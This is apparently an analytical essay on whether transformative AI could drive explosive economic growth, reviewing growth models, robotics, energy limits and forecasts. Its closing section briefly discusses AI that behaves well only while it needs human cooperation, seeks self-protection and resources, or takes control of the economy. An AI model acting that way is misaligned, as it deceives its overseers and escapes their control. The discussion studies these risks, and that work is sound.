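Assuming that AI can do every task makes the link to rapid growth much easier to defend, but AI has to be more capable to meet the definition. Someone who argues that AI will soon do 95% of cognitive tasks, and then relies on growth models in which it does 100%, has left out the automation of the remaining tasks, which economists such as Jones expect to take decades.

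## Is it enough to automate cognitive tasks when physical ones remain?

In Zeira's model, output becomes proportional to capital only when machines do all the work, and the task-based definition leaves out physical work. How much this matters depends mostly on whether AI that can think as well as a professional can also run robots, and whether those robots can build more robots. If so, automating cognitive work will lead to automating the rest. Otherwise, the economy gets a large one-off gain, and then a shortage of physical labor limits further growth.

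Physical work is a substantial part of the economy. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, report that about 30% of US workers need to use their feet or legs to do their jobs. Manual occupations account for 44% of employment and 30% of earnings. Kording and Marinescu also count surgery and classroom teaching as physical because someone has to be in the room, but Davidson would count much of that work as cognitive.

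### Unlimited AI with a fixed stock of machines

In Davidson's simulation, a fixed fraction of tasks requires machines and equipment. Neither a chemist nor an AI can do the work of a distillation column, for example. The existing equipment therefore caps output, even if AI is unlimited. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no additional capital would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up research into computer hardware by a factor of about 100.

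The ceiling rises as firms build more machines. If AI is unlimited and machines are the only scarce input, twice as many machines produce twice as much output. That is the equation Y = AK again, and Davidson's guess would raise A, the yearly output per dollar of capital, from 0.4 to 2.4. With 20% of output invested and 5% of capital wearing out each year, growth would be

0.20 × 2.40 − 0.05 = 43% a year

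A limit on AI's gain in output that looks modest when the stock of machines is fixed implies very fast growth when people can build more machines. If unlimited AI only tripled output, growth would be 19%. For growth of 30%, it would have to multiply output by about 4.4.

The 43% figure is too high to use as a forecast, because AI runs on chips and an unlimited amount of it would require building more capital. The figure also depends on AI and machines together being able to do every task. Davidson's simulation has tasks that people or AI can do and tasks that only capital can do, and a plumber's manual work doesn't fit neatly into either group. If only people can do that work, doubling the number of machines no longer doubles output.

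### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu model this problem by dividing the economy into a physical sector, which acts on the world, and an intelligence sector, which works out how to act on it well. In their model, AI can take over all the work in the intelligence sector, but the benefit of more intelligence levels off if the physical sector stays the same, which they call "intelligence saturation". For example, better teaching materials eventually stop improving a school that has the same teachers and classrooms.

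Nobody has measured how well intelligence substitutes for physical production, so they use an elasticity of 0.6, from estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing. Because this is below 1, output has a ceiling however much AI there is:

highest output = τ^(1/ρ) × P

P is the output of the physical sector, τ is that sector's weight in the economy, and ρ is −0.67 when the elasticity is 0.6. With the baseline weight of 0.2, the ceiling is about 11 times P.

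This ceiling is much higher than the word "saturation" suggests. The table applies their baseline values to an economy in which people do all the intelligence work at first and then all move into the physical sector.

| What the economy can have in unlimited amounts | Highest output (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| AI | 18 |
| AI and ordinary machines | 90 |
| AI, ordinary machines, and robots that can replace physical workers | No limit |

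An 18-fold rise over 20 years would be growth of about 16% a year. The figure is sensitive to the weight of the physical sector, which Kording and Marinescu chose for illustration. As they raise that weight from 0.1 to 0.35, the ceiling in the top row falls from 49 to 8.

The middle row shows that building more machines isn't enough if they still need human physical labor. If a warehouse has a fixed number of people to load its forklifts, adding another forklift eventually gains it nothing.

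Kording and Marinescu also give historical evidence for saturation. Computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point a year to growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. In a 2024 survey, using AI saved 1.4% of work time across all workers. These figures are weak evidence about AI that does every cognitive task, because the older technology did only a few of them and people still had to do the rest.

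Kording and Marinescu have a stronger argument about relative speed. The price of having AI do a given task has been halving roughly every six months, while capital input in the US grew only 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, so they conclude that physical inputs are almost stationary by comparison. But a company has little reason to build a factory it can't staff, so slow capital growth during a shortage of workers doesn't show how fast capital would grow if workers were plentiful. Kording and Marinescu accept that investment would probably rise as workers moved into the physical sector, though most of their simulations hold physical capital fixed.

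### Hardware and software

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, start from a very similar equation and expect growth to speed up. Their production function is

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

K is physical capital, including computers and robots, and H is human cognitive work. The function G combines human and artificial thinking into a single supply of instructions. Hardware and instructions are poor substitutes for each other. For example, lifting a girder takes both a crane and an operator.

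For now, human thinking is the bottleneck, and a society can't manufacture more brains. Once AI can supply all the instructions, hardware becomes the bottleneck instead, and nearly all income eventually goes to hardware owners. But people can invest output in building more hardware. In the long run, hardware, instructions and output all grow at the same rate, which depends on how fast the economy can build machines.

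Both models have a physical bottleneck. Kording and Marinescu mostly examine what happens while it stays the same size, and Growiec and colleagues examine what happens when people can enlarge it. The assumption of fixed capital may be closer to the truth for the first few years after AI takes over cognitive work, but it is hard to defend over decades.

Growiec and colleagues also leave out any shortage of physical labour, because people in their model supply only thinking and machines carry out every physical action. They accept in a footnote that a shortage of robots could favour manual workers for a while, since automating physical work may take longer than automating cognitive work.

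### AI directing people

AI could ease the shortage of physical workers before there were many robots. Plumbers and electricians are scarce in large part because their work requires knowledge that an AI could supply, so people who lost office jobs could do physical work without years of training. If 30% of workers do physical jobs now and everyone else joined them, there would be about 3.3 times as many physical workers.

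That would be a large gain, but it could happen only once. It would also be smaller in practice, because some office workers couldn't lift heavy loads all day, and others would refuse to.

Instructions are also a poor substitute for skill in some kinds of work. A surgeon's brain controls tiny movements of the fingers, and that control is a cognitive task under Davidson's definition. An AI that could work out exactly how the fingers should move might still be unable to get a beginner to move them that way, so it would need a machine to control instead.

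### AI running robots

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Animators have to understand how bodies move, and mechanical engineers have to predict how objects behave under force. Other remote jobs require real-time control. An AI that could do all these jobs would have most of the abilities needed to control a machine.

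The machines themselves are less of an obstacle than the intelligence needed to control them. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but engineers had to program every movement in advance. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them too. These cases show that a machine can do skilled physical work when something intelligent controls it.

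Davidson's definition makes the argument stronger than Binder does, because operating a robot from another room is plainly work that someone can do remotely. AI that performed literally every cognitive task would therefore have to run robots at least as well as a professional operator. (Few people earned a living this way in 2020, so an AI that couldn't do it might still get a score of practically 100%.)

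The argument doesn't show that robots would match human hands. Operators often work more slowly through a remote manipulator than with their own hands, and they use one mainly where a person can't safely go. Better control would help, but a gripper with little sense of touch may still have trouble handling a tangled cable.

Progress in AI is already making robots more dexterous. Binder reports that developers now train AI on recordings of people operating machines by remote control, and that the resulting systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Factory robots also have to be reliable. A robot that handled 100 parts an hour and got 95% of them right would fail about five times an hour, and someone would have to deal with the failures.

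Large language models can also run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and hobbyists have wired them into homemade robots. These cases bear more directly on Binder's claim because they test whether general intelligence carries over to controlling a body. So far the models mainly make high-level decisions, such as what the machine should do next, and that ability carries over more easily than dexterity. Today's AI is also far from performing every cognitive task, so these examples don't show how well an AI that met the definition would control a body.

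### Robots that build robots

AI-controlled robots could raise output a great deal, but growth can continue only if the economy can make more robots without running out of workers. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, state this as a condition on the industry that makes robots. If capital becomes cheap enough compared with labour, that industry must be able to replace all its human workers with robots.

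Suppose building each robot takes ten hours of human work that no machine can do. As the economy grows and wages rise, that work becomes more expensive, and so do robots. The fixed supply of human labour therefore still limits growth, through the production of robots. If robots can do that work as well, the price of a robot depends only on the cost of capital. Rising wages then make robots increasingly attractive to every other industry.

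Ray and Mookherjee show that income per person can keep growing with no technical progress, provided that enough people are patient enough to save and robots take over the whole chain of work that produces more machines, from the mine to the assembly line. Other physical work, such as hairdressing and childcare, doesn't have to be automated.

### How fast could robots multiply?

Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how fast the economy could reproduce itself if robots and computers replaced all human labour and production methods stayed the same. The estimate uses US government tables of what each industry buys from every other. The steel industry, for example, buys ore, electricity and machinery, and the machinery industry buys steel.

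The central estimate assumes robots that cost $30,000. A robot that runs almost all the time works as many hours as about four full-time employees, so it costs roughly $7,500 for each worker it replaces. A share of a data centre adds about $3,300. At this total price per machine worker, the earlier calculation with Zeira's model gives growth of about 29% a year when people invest 20% of output.

That result depends on robots working as fast as people and almost nonstop. If each robot replaced only one person, the cost per worker would be about $33,000, and growth in the same calculation would be 11%. Humanoid robots now cost a few hundred thousand dollars, though makers produce them in small numbers. Kording and Marinescu cite the slow fall in robot prices as a reason to expect saturation. But by their figures, the average industrial robot already costs about $20,000, so robots' lack of skill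 may be a bigger obstacle than their price.

| What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Production of mature types of robot | 10–16 months |
| Automated economy that reinvests everything | 1.2 years |
| The same, with robots and computing ten times as expensive | 2.1 years |
| Automated economy that reinvests half its output | 20 months |
| Automated economy with production methods redesigned for robots | 4–8 months |

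The top row comes from a 2025 study by Epoch AI, and the others are Binder's estimates. One to two years seems reasonable for robots once the industry is well established. The shorter times in the last row depend on several improvements all working together.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* also cites Epoch AI's finding that manufacturers could plausibly produce 5–15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged. If production then doubled every 10 to 16 months and no robots wore out, the world would have a billion of them about five to nine years later. Working round the clock at human speed, they could work as many hours as about four billion full-time workers.

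The first few years would be slower, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder expects that if AI could do all the work tomorrow, US energy production would take about four years to double, and about two more to double again.

Averages across large industries can also hide a bottleneck. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that advanced chips depend on a complicated supply chain with long delays, and that extra spending might not speed it up much. Binder doubted this but hadn't studied chip-making in detail. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has been doubling about every ten months, which suggests the industry can expand quickly, but part of that increase came from better chips, and Binder's calculation assumes no technical progress.

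### Energy, materials and land

Growiec and Prettner assume that energy won't hold back growth, but it is probably the tightest physical constraint. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, counting everything that goes into it. This takes about a month for electricity from today's mix of power stations, but it would take 1.6 years in an economy that ran on solar power, far longer than for steel or machine tools.

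| Energy source | Doubling time of an automated economy |
|---|---|
| Today's mix, mainly fossil fuels | 11 months |
| The same, with oil and gas five times as hard to extract | 1.2 years |
| Nuclear power | 1.4 years |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries | 1.5 years |

These figures are based on the assumptions that factories run day and night and that all output goes into further growth. Four hours of batteries wouldn't power a factory through the night, as Binder acknowledges, so a reliable solar economy would grow more slowly than the rate in the last row.

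Oil would run short first, because building enough equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

Metals are less of a problem, since mining is only about 1% of output and most metals have substitutes. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Binder expects miners in an economy ten times as large to use ore with about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, extracting copper takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Manufacturers could replace most copper wiring with aluminium, which is bulkier but weighs half as much for the same current.

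The land available for solar panels limits how large the economy can grow. Panels covering all the world's land could supply about 330 times as much power as people use today, enough for the economy to double a little over eight times. Nobody would want to cover all of it, but covering a tenth would still allow five doublings. If the economy doubled every year and a half and output per unit of energy stayed the same, it would reach the one-tenth limit in under eight years and the full limit in about thirteen.

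Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* puts the maximum from solar power on Earth at about 3,000 times what the economy captures now. That is nine times Binder's figure, but because growth compounds, reaching it would take only about three more doublings.

Heat is a limit too. If people used 100 times as much energy as today and got it all from nuclear power, the waste heat would warm the Earth about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels mostly avoid this, because they capture energy that would have warmed the ground anyway.

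*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that such constraints rule out explosive growth altogether. More efficient technology leads people to use more of it, so energy use keeps rising, and faster product cycles use up more materials. This is a good reason to doubt that physical output can double every year for a century. But five doublings would bring it to 32 times its current size, which the estimates for land and metals allow.

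## How fast would GDP grow?

Land, energy and metals are sufficient for a much larger economy, but we can't infer from this how quickly it would grow. The growth models give good reason to expect faster growth once AI and robots can do most of the work, but weaker support for any particular rate, including 30%. Estimates of AI's effect range from adding less than a tenth of a percentage point to annual growth to making output more than double every year.

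### Where the 30% line comes from

The 30% threshold is a round number for ten times the world economy's average growth rate since 1900, which is about 3% a year. It wasn't derived from a growth model, and nothing in the theory changes between 25% and 35%. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether the economy could grow at 30% a year, doubling every two to three years. The question came from Cotra's forecast that AI would probably raise growth to 20–30% by 2100. That forecast would have to be wrong if economics gave strong reasons to expect 3% growth for the rest of the century.

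*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses almost the same threshold but requires world output to exceed its previous peak by 30%, so an economy that is only recovering from a disaster doesn't count.

The historical case for such growth is that growth has been accelerating for thousands of years. Davidson notes in the 2021 report that growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. Another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%. His colleague David Roodman fitted a simple curve to data going back to 10,000 BCE, and if the curve continued, output would become infinite by 2047.

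The same kind of curve implies that the world economy should already be growing by about 7% a year, but the actual recent rate is about 3.5%. Davidson built a version that starts from the actual rate, which delays explosive growth by about 40 years. The ancient figures are also very uncertain. Ben Garfinkel, who examined them at greater length, disagreed with Davidson about whether they show growth speeding up before the industrial revolution. If growth didn't speed up before then, there was only one large jump, and so there is no long-run trend to extrapolate.

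Another objection is that 30% is far above any growth rate on record. Even China, while catching up with richer countries, never sustained more than about 10%. Davidson replies that the same reasoning would have wrongly ruled out growth of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900, which were both unprecedented at the time. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls 30% impossible, but it isn't a reason to expect 30%. The better argument is that growth stopped accelerating when richer people stopped having more children, and machines that replace workers could make it accelerate again.

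Davidson's own odds in 2021 were cautious. He gave a better than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive this century, and a better than one-in-three chance that it would then cause explosive growth. Together these give more than 10%, and his personal figure was about 30%. (Erdil and Besiroglu cite the 30% as the chance if advanced AI arrives, but Davidson meant the overall chance.)

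### Three arguments for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu consider AI that can replace people across most or all of the economy, including physical work. One of their arguments is that growth will accelerate once output can be spent on machine researchers, but this doesn't establish when growth would reach 30%.

Their second argument does produce a rate, and it works even if technology stands still. Growth exceeds 30% a year if

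cost of a machine worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people invest. If they invest 20%, a machine worker can cost at most about $15,000. At 40%, it can cost about $40,000. With the usual estimate of the brain's processing power and the chip prices of 2023, enough computing power to match one worker also cost about $15,000, so the condition was only just met.

That is a very narrow pass. If the brain does ten times more computation than assumed, as some serious estimates allow, the machine worker costs $150,000 and people would have to invest everything they produced. The calculation also leaves out the cost of a robot body and assumes that chips hardly wear out. If 30% of the capital wore out each year, people would have to invest 40% of output. However, the price of computing was halving about every two and a half years, which would cut the cost tenfold in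 a little over eight years. The earlier calculation with Zeira's model, which included some wear and tear, put the maximum price at $10,500, so the two methods roughly agree.

The third argument is that a one-off gain can cause explosive growth while it lasts. If AI can do unlimited amounts of 90% of tasks and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. An economy that made this gain in less than about 17 years would grow by more than 30% a year on average, even though people still did a tenth of the tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu think this argument is less robust than the other two, partly because AI wouldn't be unlimited. They estimated that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

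### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu then judge how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Likely to prevent explosive growth? |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely |
| AI takes over tasks too slowly | Unlikely |
| People can't get AI to do reliably what they want | Unlikely |
| GDP statistics miss the growth | Unlikely |
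| Research becomes too difficult | Very unlikely |
| People prefer goods and services made by people | Very unlikely |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| The laws of physics limit output | Very unlikely |

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that regulation may not last, because the prospect of a tenfold gain in output, and of the military power it would bring, gives every government a strong reason to relax its rules before its rivals do. This is a better argument than their comparison with England, which banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution. Smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad anyway, and England had given up by the 1840s. The comparison isn't very close, because England used the machines freely and was trying to keep them from rivals, which is harder than keeping AI out of a country's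 own hospitals and courts.

On scarce inputs, they start from the historical record, in which growth has sped up roughly thirtyfold since the first farmers and one new bottleneck has appeared, when population stopped rising with output. A standard rule for estimating the chance of rare events then gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold again. They put the chance well below 40% because none of the specific candidates looks tight enough. One past bottleneck is very little evidence, though, and people in 1850 might not have listed falling birth rates as a candidate.

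One of the more convincing objections is that automation could be slow. If output rose ten-thousandfold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that estimates of how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the first suggest 30 to 40 years at the very most. Also, when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, most of the gain comes at the end, as AI takes over the last bottlenecks. Automating tasks at a steady pace would then produce slow growth for decades and extremely fast growth in the final years.

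Even if each of the nine objections is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, the chance that at least one does can be high. If "unlikely" meant a 15% chance and "very unlikely" 5%, and the objections were independent, the chance that none of them prevented explosive growth would be only 36%. But they aren't independent, since several depend on the same elasticity of substitution, and very capable AI could help people get round several bottlenecks at once. This makes it more likely that all nine fail. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth is "about as likely as not", and that odds below 20% would be unreasonably low.

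These odds don't apply directly to AI that performs only the cognitive tasks. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* argues that automating every remote job would raise output significantly but probably wouldn't cause explosive growth on its own, because most jobs also require physical action. Someone who accepts Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds would still need to multiply them by the chance that capable robots will follow.

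### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, starts with AI's training rather than with a finished machine worker. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three core production functions, for goods and services, research into computer hardware, and research into AI software. Each combines people, capital and computing power. At every step, the model calculates how large a training run the world can afford and how many tasks the resulting AI can do. That AI then adds to output and to both kinds of research, so the next training run is larger. Once AI can readily automate about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" and spend much more.

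Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with different assumptions. The table gives the median doubling time of world output, and the equivalent annual growth rate, at several dates before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks.

| Years before full cognitive automation | Doubling time of world output | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3.3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 8.6% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
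| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% |

Growth of 30% a year means doubling every 2.6 years, so the median passes the threshold a little more than two years before AI can do everything. (Each figure is a separate median across all the runs, so no single run has to follow this path.)

Growth gets this high while people still do some of the cognitive work because AI takes over tasks so quickly. In the median run, AI goes from 20% of tasks to 100% in about three years. By Davidson's simplest formula, going from 20% to 50% raises output by 60%, even if AI does no more of each task than people did before. If that happens within a year, growth for that year is 60%. The simulation therefore reaches explosive growth through a very fast series of one-off gains, before machines do all the work.

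Davidson warns that the model leaves out delays between developing AI and using it, "strongly suggesting that these GWP growth rates are too high". The simulation also doesn't let AI speed up research outside computing, which pushes its growth estimates down. But over two or three years, slow adoption probably matters more than the missing inventions, because firms would need time to adopt those too.

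Davidson expects shorter delays in AI research and chip-making than elsewhere. He also thinks AI well above human ability might speed up its own adoption, in which case the economic effect could be small for years and then arrive almost all at once.

### Estimates with smaller task shares

Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios run only to 2030 and cover only cognitive work. Each assumes a share of the economy's tasks that AI can help with or take over, and a share of those tasks for which people actually use it. Multiplying the two gives the share of all the economy's tasks for which people use AI.

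| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use it for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's share of all tasks | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI performs 30% of all tasks, which is almost half of today's cognitive work. Growth is still rising when the scenario ends, so 15% isn't an upper limit. Korinek and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also leave out advances in robotics and much of the feedback between research and automation, so their model can't produce the runaway growth that some other models do.

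The result depends heavily on how quickly the economy can add capital. If the supply of capital responds only weakly to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21% higher in 2030 than it would be without AI. If investors supply as much as firms want at the usual return, GDP is 43% higher. The baseline estimate is a 32% increase.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate the growth that AI's biggest investors must expect, without using task shares. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecast a total of about $755 billion for 2026. To break even on spending from 2024 to 2027, the AI sector would have to become about 2.7 times as productive. This would add only 5% to total output, because the sector was only about 3% of the economy.

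Wachter and Wachter then allow for up to two more leaps of the same size by 2030, each with a 50% chance:

| Further leaps | Probability | Total addition to GDP by 2030 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.8 points |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 8.3 points |

(The yearly averages are the total divided by seven. With compounding, the last is 6.8%.) They call the bottom row the "singularity" scenario, although its growth is nowhere near 30%, let alone infinite. They infer from stock prices a 4% chance each year of another leap, which implies long-run growth of about 7% once AI makes up most of the economy.

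The investment data support only the top row. The 50% chances are an assumption, chosen to represent maximum uncertainty. Even the top row holds only if the companies are right, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that they may be caught up in a bubble or overbuilding because each hopes to win the whole market. Railway and telephone companies have done both. Still, investors lose money if they are wrong, so their decisions are a useful check on forecasts made by people with no money at stake.

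The low end of the range is economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, cited by Wachter and Wachter, that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario has a slightly larger effect on GDP, so their model would give about the same figure as Acemoglu's if AI did or helped with a little under 4% of tasks. We can therefore infer almost nothing from his estimate about AI that performs every cognitive task.

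Like the Full Takeoff Model, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the economy up to full automation, but it replaces some of Davidson's rough assumptions about investment. A hypothetical planner chooses how much to spend on chips, research and other capital to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Building chips or factories faster costs more, which slows the expansion. Users set how much computing power full automation requires, how well AI's work substitutes for people's, and whether displaced workers all find other tasks or all leave the workforce.

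*GATE* produces a separate growth path for each set of assumptions, which makes it useful for finding out which assumptions a forecast of 30% growth requires. However, it treats manual and cognitive tasks alike, so it can't show what happens if AI masters every cognitive task while robots lag behind. It also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI.

### What experts and the public expect

Economists have generally expected growth far below 30% a year. In the most thorough survey of growth experts that Davidson could find in 2021, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in GDP per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. Their average estimate was 2.1%. A single decade of 30% growth, with 2% in all the other years, would push an 80-year average just above 5%, so their answers imply that even one such decade is unlikely.

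But the survey gave the economists growth figures for the twentieth century and no information about AI, and they rated their expertise on the question at only 6 out of 10. It is good evidence that economists didn't expect explosive growth before modern AI, but weak evidence about what they would expect if AI could do every cognitive task. Moll and Imas, who take rapid AI progress into account, still expect only 4–5% growth in advanced economies.

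In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, how much people would use it, and how much time it would save. The median respondent expected AI to manage six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do. Korinek and colleagues then used their model to calculate the GDP growth implied by each person's answers. The median for 2030 was 5.3%.

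### Task shares or models?

The three scenarios for 2030 use the same model, so their results differ only because of their assumptions. In that model, the productivity gain is roughly proportional to AI's share of tasks multiplied by the gain on each task. From the modest scenario to the extreme one, the share rises 7.5-fold and the gain per task about 2.7-fold, which makes the effect about 20 times as large. The rise in share combines a threefold increase from wider use with a 2.5-fold increase from greater ability.

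We can put the same task shares into Davidson's simple formula to see how much the choice of model adds. Its lower bound assumes that AI does as much of each task as people did, and its upper bound assumes unlimited AI and an elasticity of 0.67.

| AI's share of tasks | GDP gain in the 2030 scenarios | Davidson's lower bound | Davidson's upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.6% | 4% | 13% |
| 12% | 8.3% | 14% | 47% |
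| 30% | 32% | 43% | 192% |

Davidson's figures are higher partly because AI takes over each task completely in his formula, while in the scenarios it sometimes only helps a worker. His formula also assumes that everyone moves into new work at once. Moving down a column multiplies the gain by ten to twenty, and moving across a row multiplies it by six to eight. So for the next few years, assumptions about AI account for somewhat more of the disagreement than assumptions about economics.

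As AI gets closer to performing every task, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and then the price of machine workers, matter far more. Acemoglu and the AI companies disagree mainly about what AI will do, whereas Jones and Davidson could expect very different growth even if they agreed completely about that.

### Delays in using AI

How long firms take to adopt AI can determine whether growth is explosive or merely fast. The table shows three possible one-off gains, each spread evenly over different periods. The world would gain 50% by saving its whole wage bill. Davidson guesses that unlimited AI would bring a sixfold gain with no extra machines or equipment, and the hundredfold gain comes from Erdil and Besiroglu.

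| Total gain in output | Growth if it takes 3 years | 10 years | 30 years | Longest period that gives 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14% | 4% | 1.4% | 1.5 years |
| Sixfold | 82% | 20% | 6% | 7 years |
| Hundredfold | 364% | 58% | 17% | 18 years |

Davidson expected deployment to take about ten years after AI became capable. A sixfold gain spread over ten years is about 20% growth a year, which is well short of the 30% threshold but still faster than any decade of growth on record. Extra machines and new technology could bring growth back above 30%.

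AI adoption is still at an early stage. Korinek and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey from late 2025 in which 18% of firms used AI. Even those firms used it for only some of their work, so the researchers assume in their scenarios that in mid-2026 people were using AI for about a tenth of the work it could help with. Very capable AI could do much of the work of preparing firms to use it, such as reorganising their records, which is the best reason to expect it to spread faster than electricity or computers did.

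### Falling prices and new goods

Some of what AI produces may barely appear in GDP. Suppose AI made legal advice so cheap that people used ten times as much but spent only a third as much on it. Legal advice would then have a smaller weight in GDP, and further increases in its use would add less and less to measured growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu show that real GDP grows at exactly the same rate as consumers' satisfaction if prices reflect how much people value a little more of each thing and their preferences follow the standard formula for substitution. Cheap advice has a low weight in GDP because, once people have plenty of it, more does them little good. The result doesn't apply to things that matter for reasons other than consumers' satisfaction. For example, a country's output of drones and computer chips could grow explosively while its GDP grew at an ordinary rate.

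New products are a more serious problem. Statistical agencies can take years to include them, as happened with electric vehicles. If someone stops paying an accountant $500 and gets the same help from a free chatbot, the agency should record a fall in the price of accounting, but if it treats the chatbot as an unrelated product, it records $500 less output.

Past errors of this kind have been small. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a 2017 estimate by Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik that counting free online content would have raised US growth by about 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014, when growth averaged 2.5%. Other researchers found larger effects, but still only tenths of a point. To make 30% growth look like 10%, statisticians would have to miss 20 percentage points every year. Errors that large are hard to believe, even though AI could well produce more free services than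 the early internet did, and help with unpaid work at home mostly falls outside GDP. An economy growing at 30% a year would also use far more electricity, steel and chips, which are easy to count.

### What current growth can tell us

Real US GDP grew 2.2% over the year to the last quarter of 2025, an ordinary rate. Wachter and Wachter report that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of that growth, and that companies' spending on equipment would have fallen without it. The five big investors' forecasts imply a further increase in spending in 2026 equal to about 1.2% of US GDP, though part of that pays for imported chips and for data centres in other countries.

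This spending is not yet evidence that AI makes the economy more productive. A data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, even if nobody ever uses it. Investment can push up growth only while it keeps rising. If the companies spent the same amount every year, the spending would add nothing further to growth unless the AI itself raised output.

Nearly every forecast also implies ordinary growth for now. In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, GDP follows almost the same path until the end of 2027, whether growth later reaches 2.4% or 15%. In Davidson's simulation, world output grows at a normal 3.3% ten years before full cognitive automation.

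Current growth figures are harder to reconcile with the shortest forecasts. If AI could automate all cognitive work by the end of 2027, Davidson's median figures imply that world output would have been growing by about 33% a year at the end of 2025. The US economy, where AI companies invest most heavily, was growing by 2.2%. Either full automation isn't that close, or GDP responds to AI much more slowly than the simulation assumes. Davidson's warning about deployment makes the second explanation quite plausible, so slow growth is weak evidence that very capable AI is still far away.

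## What does the word "aligned" add, and when does the choice of definition matter?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish offer their task-based definition as one of *aligned* transformative AI, but its wording doesn't require alignment. An AI that could perform every cognitive task as well as a professional would meet the definition even if it intended to seize power. A task-based definition therefore needs alignment as a separate condition.

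Growiec and Prettner separate alignment from capability, and define alignment as the compatibility of the AI's goals with the long-run flourishing of humankind. They cite the orthogonality principle, Nick Bostrom's claim that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. Working out what people value is itself a cognitive task, which judges and counsellors do for a living, so AI that met the task-based definition would be good at it. But a successful fraudster is also good at working out what people value, without sharing those values. The orthogonality principle implies only that capable AI could have harmful goals, not that it probably will.

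Davidson's "readily" condition rules out some misaligned AI, because no firm would profit from a system that openly sabotaged the firm's accounts. But it doesn't rule out an AI that behaves well only while it needs people's cooperation. Growiec and Prettner think training on human feedback could produce such an AI, since that training rewards whatever earns approval. They also argue that almost any open-ended goal gives an AI reasons to protect itself and acquire resources.

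### Cases the growth-based pair leaves out

Chow and colleagues' main definitions are based on outcomes: growth above 30% a year for aligned AI, and human extinction for unaligned AI. These definitions can be applied without knowing the AI's goals, but some futures get an odd label or none at all.

| Hypothetical future | Label under the growth-based pair |
|---|---|
| Helpful AI does every task, and growth is 5% | Neither |
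| AI takes control, leaves people alive and lets the economy stagnate | Neither |
| AI owns most of the economy, which grows 35% a year, and people gain nothing | Aligned |
| Growth is 35% for ten years, and then AI kills everyone | Both |
| Terrorists use an obedient AI to design a disease that kills everyone | Unaligned |

The future in the top row could easily happen, because in Zeira's model, if machines are expensive enough, growth can stay near 3% even when they can do all the work.

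AI could also take control without killing anyone, and perhaps without violence. Growiec and Prettner expect firms to hand more and more decisions to AI, because those that keep slower human managers will lose to competitors that don't. For them, existential catastrophe includes both extinction and a future in which people survive but are permanently in a drastically worse position.

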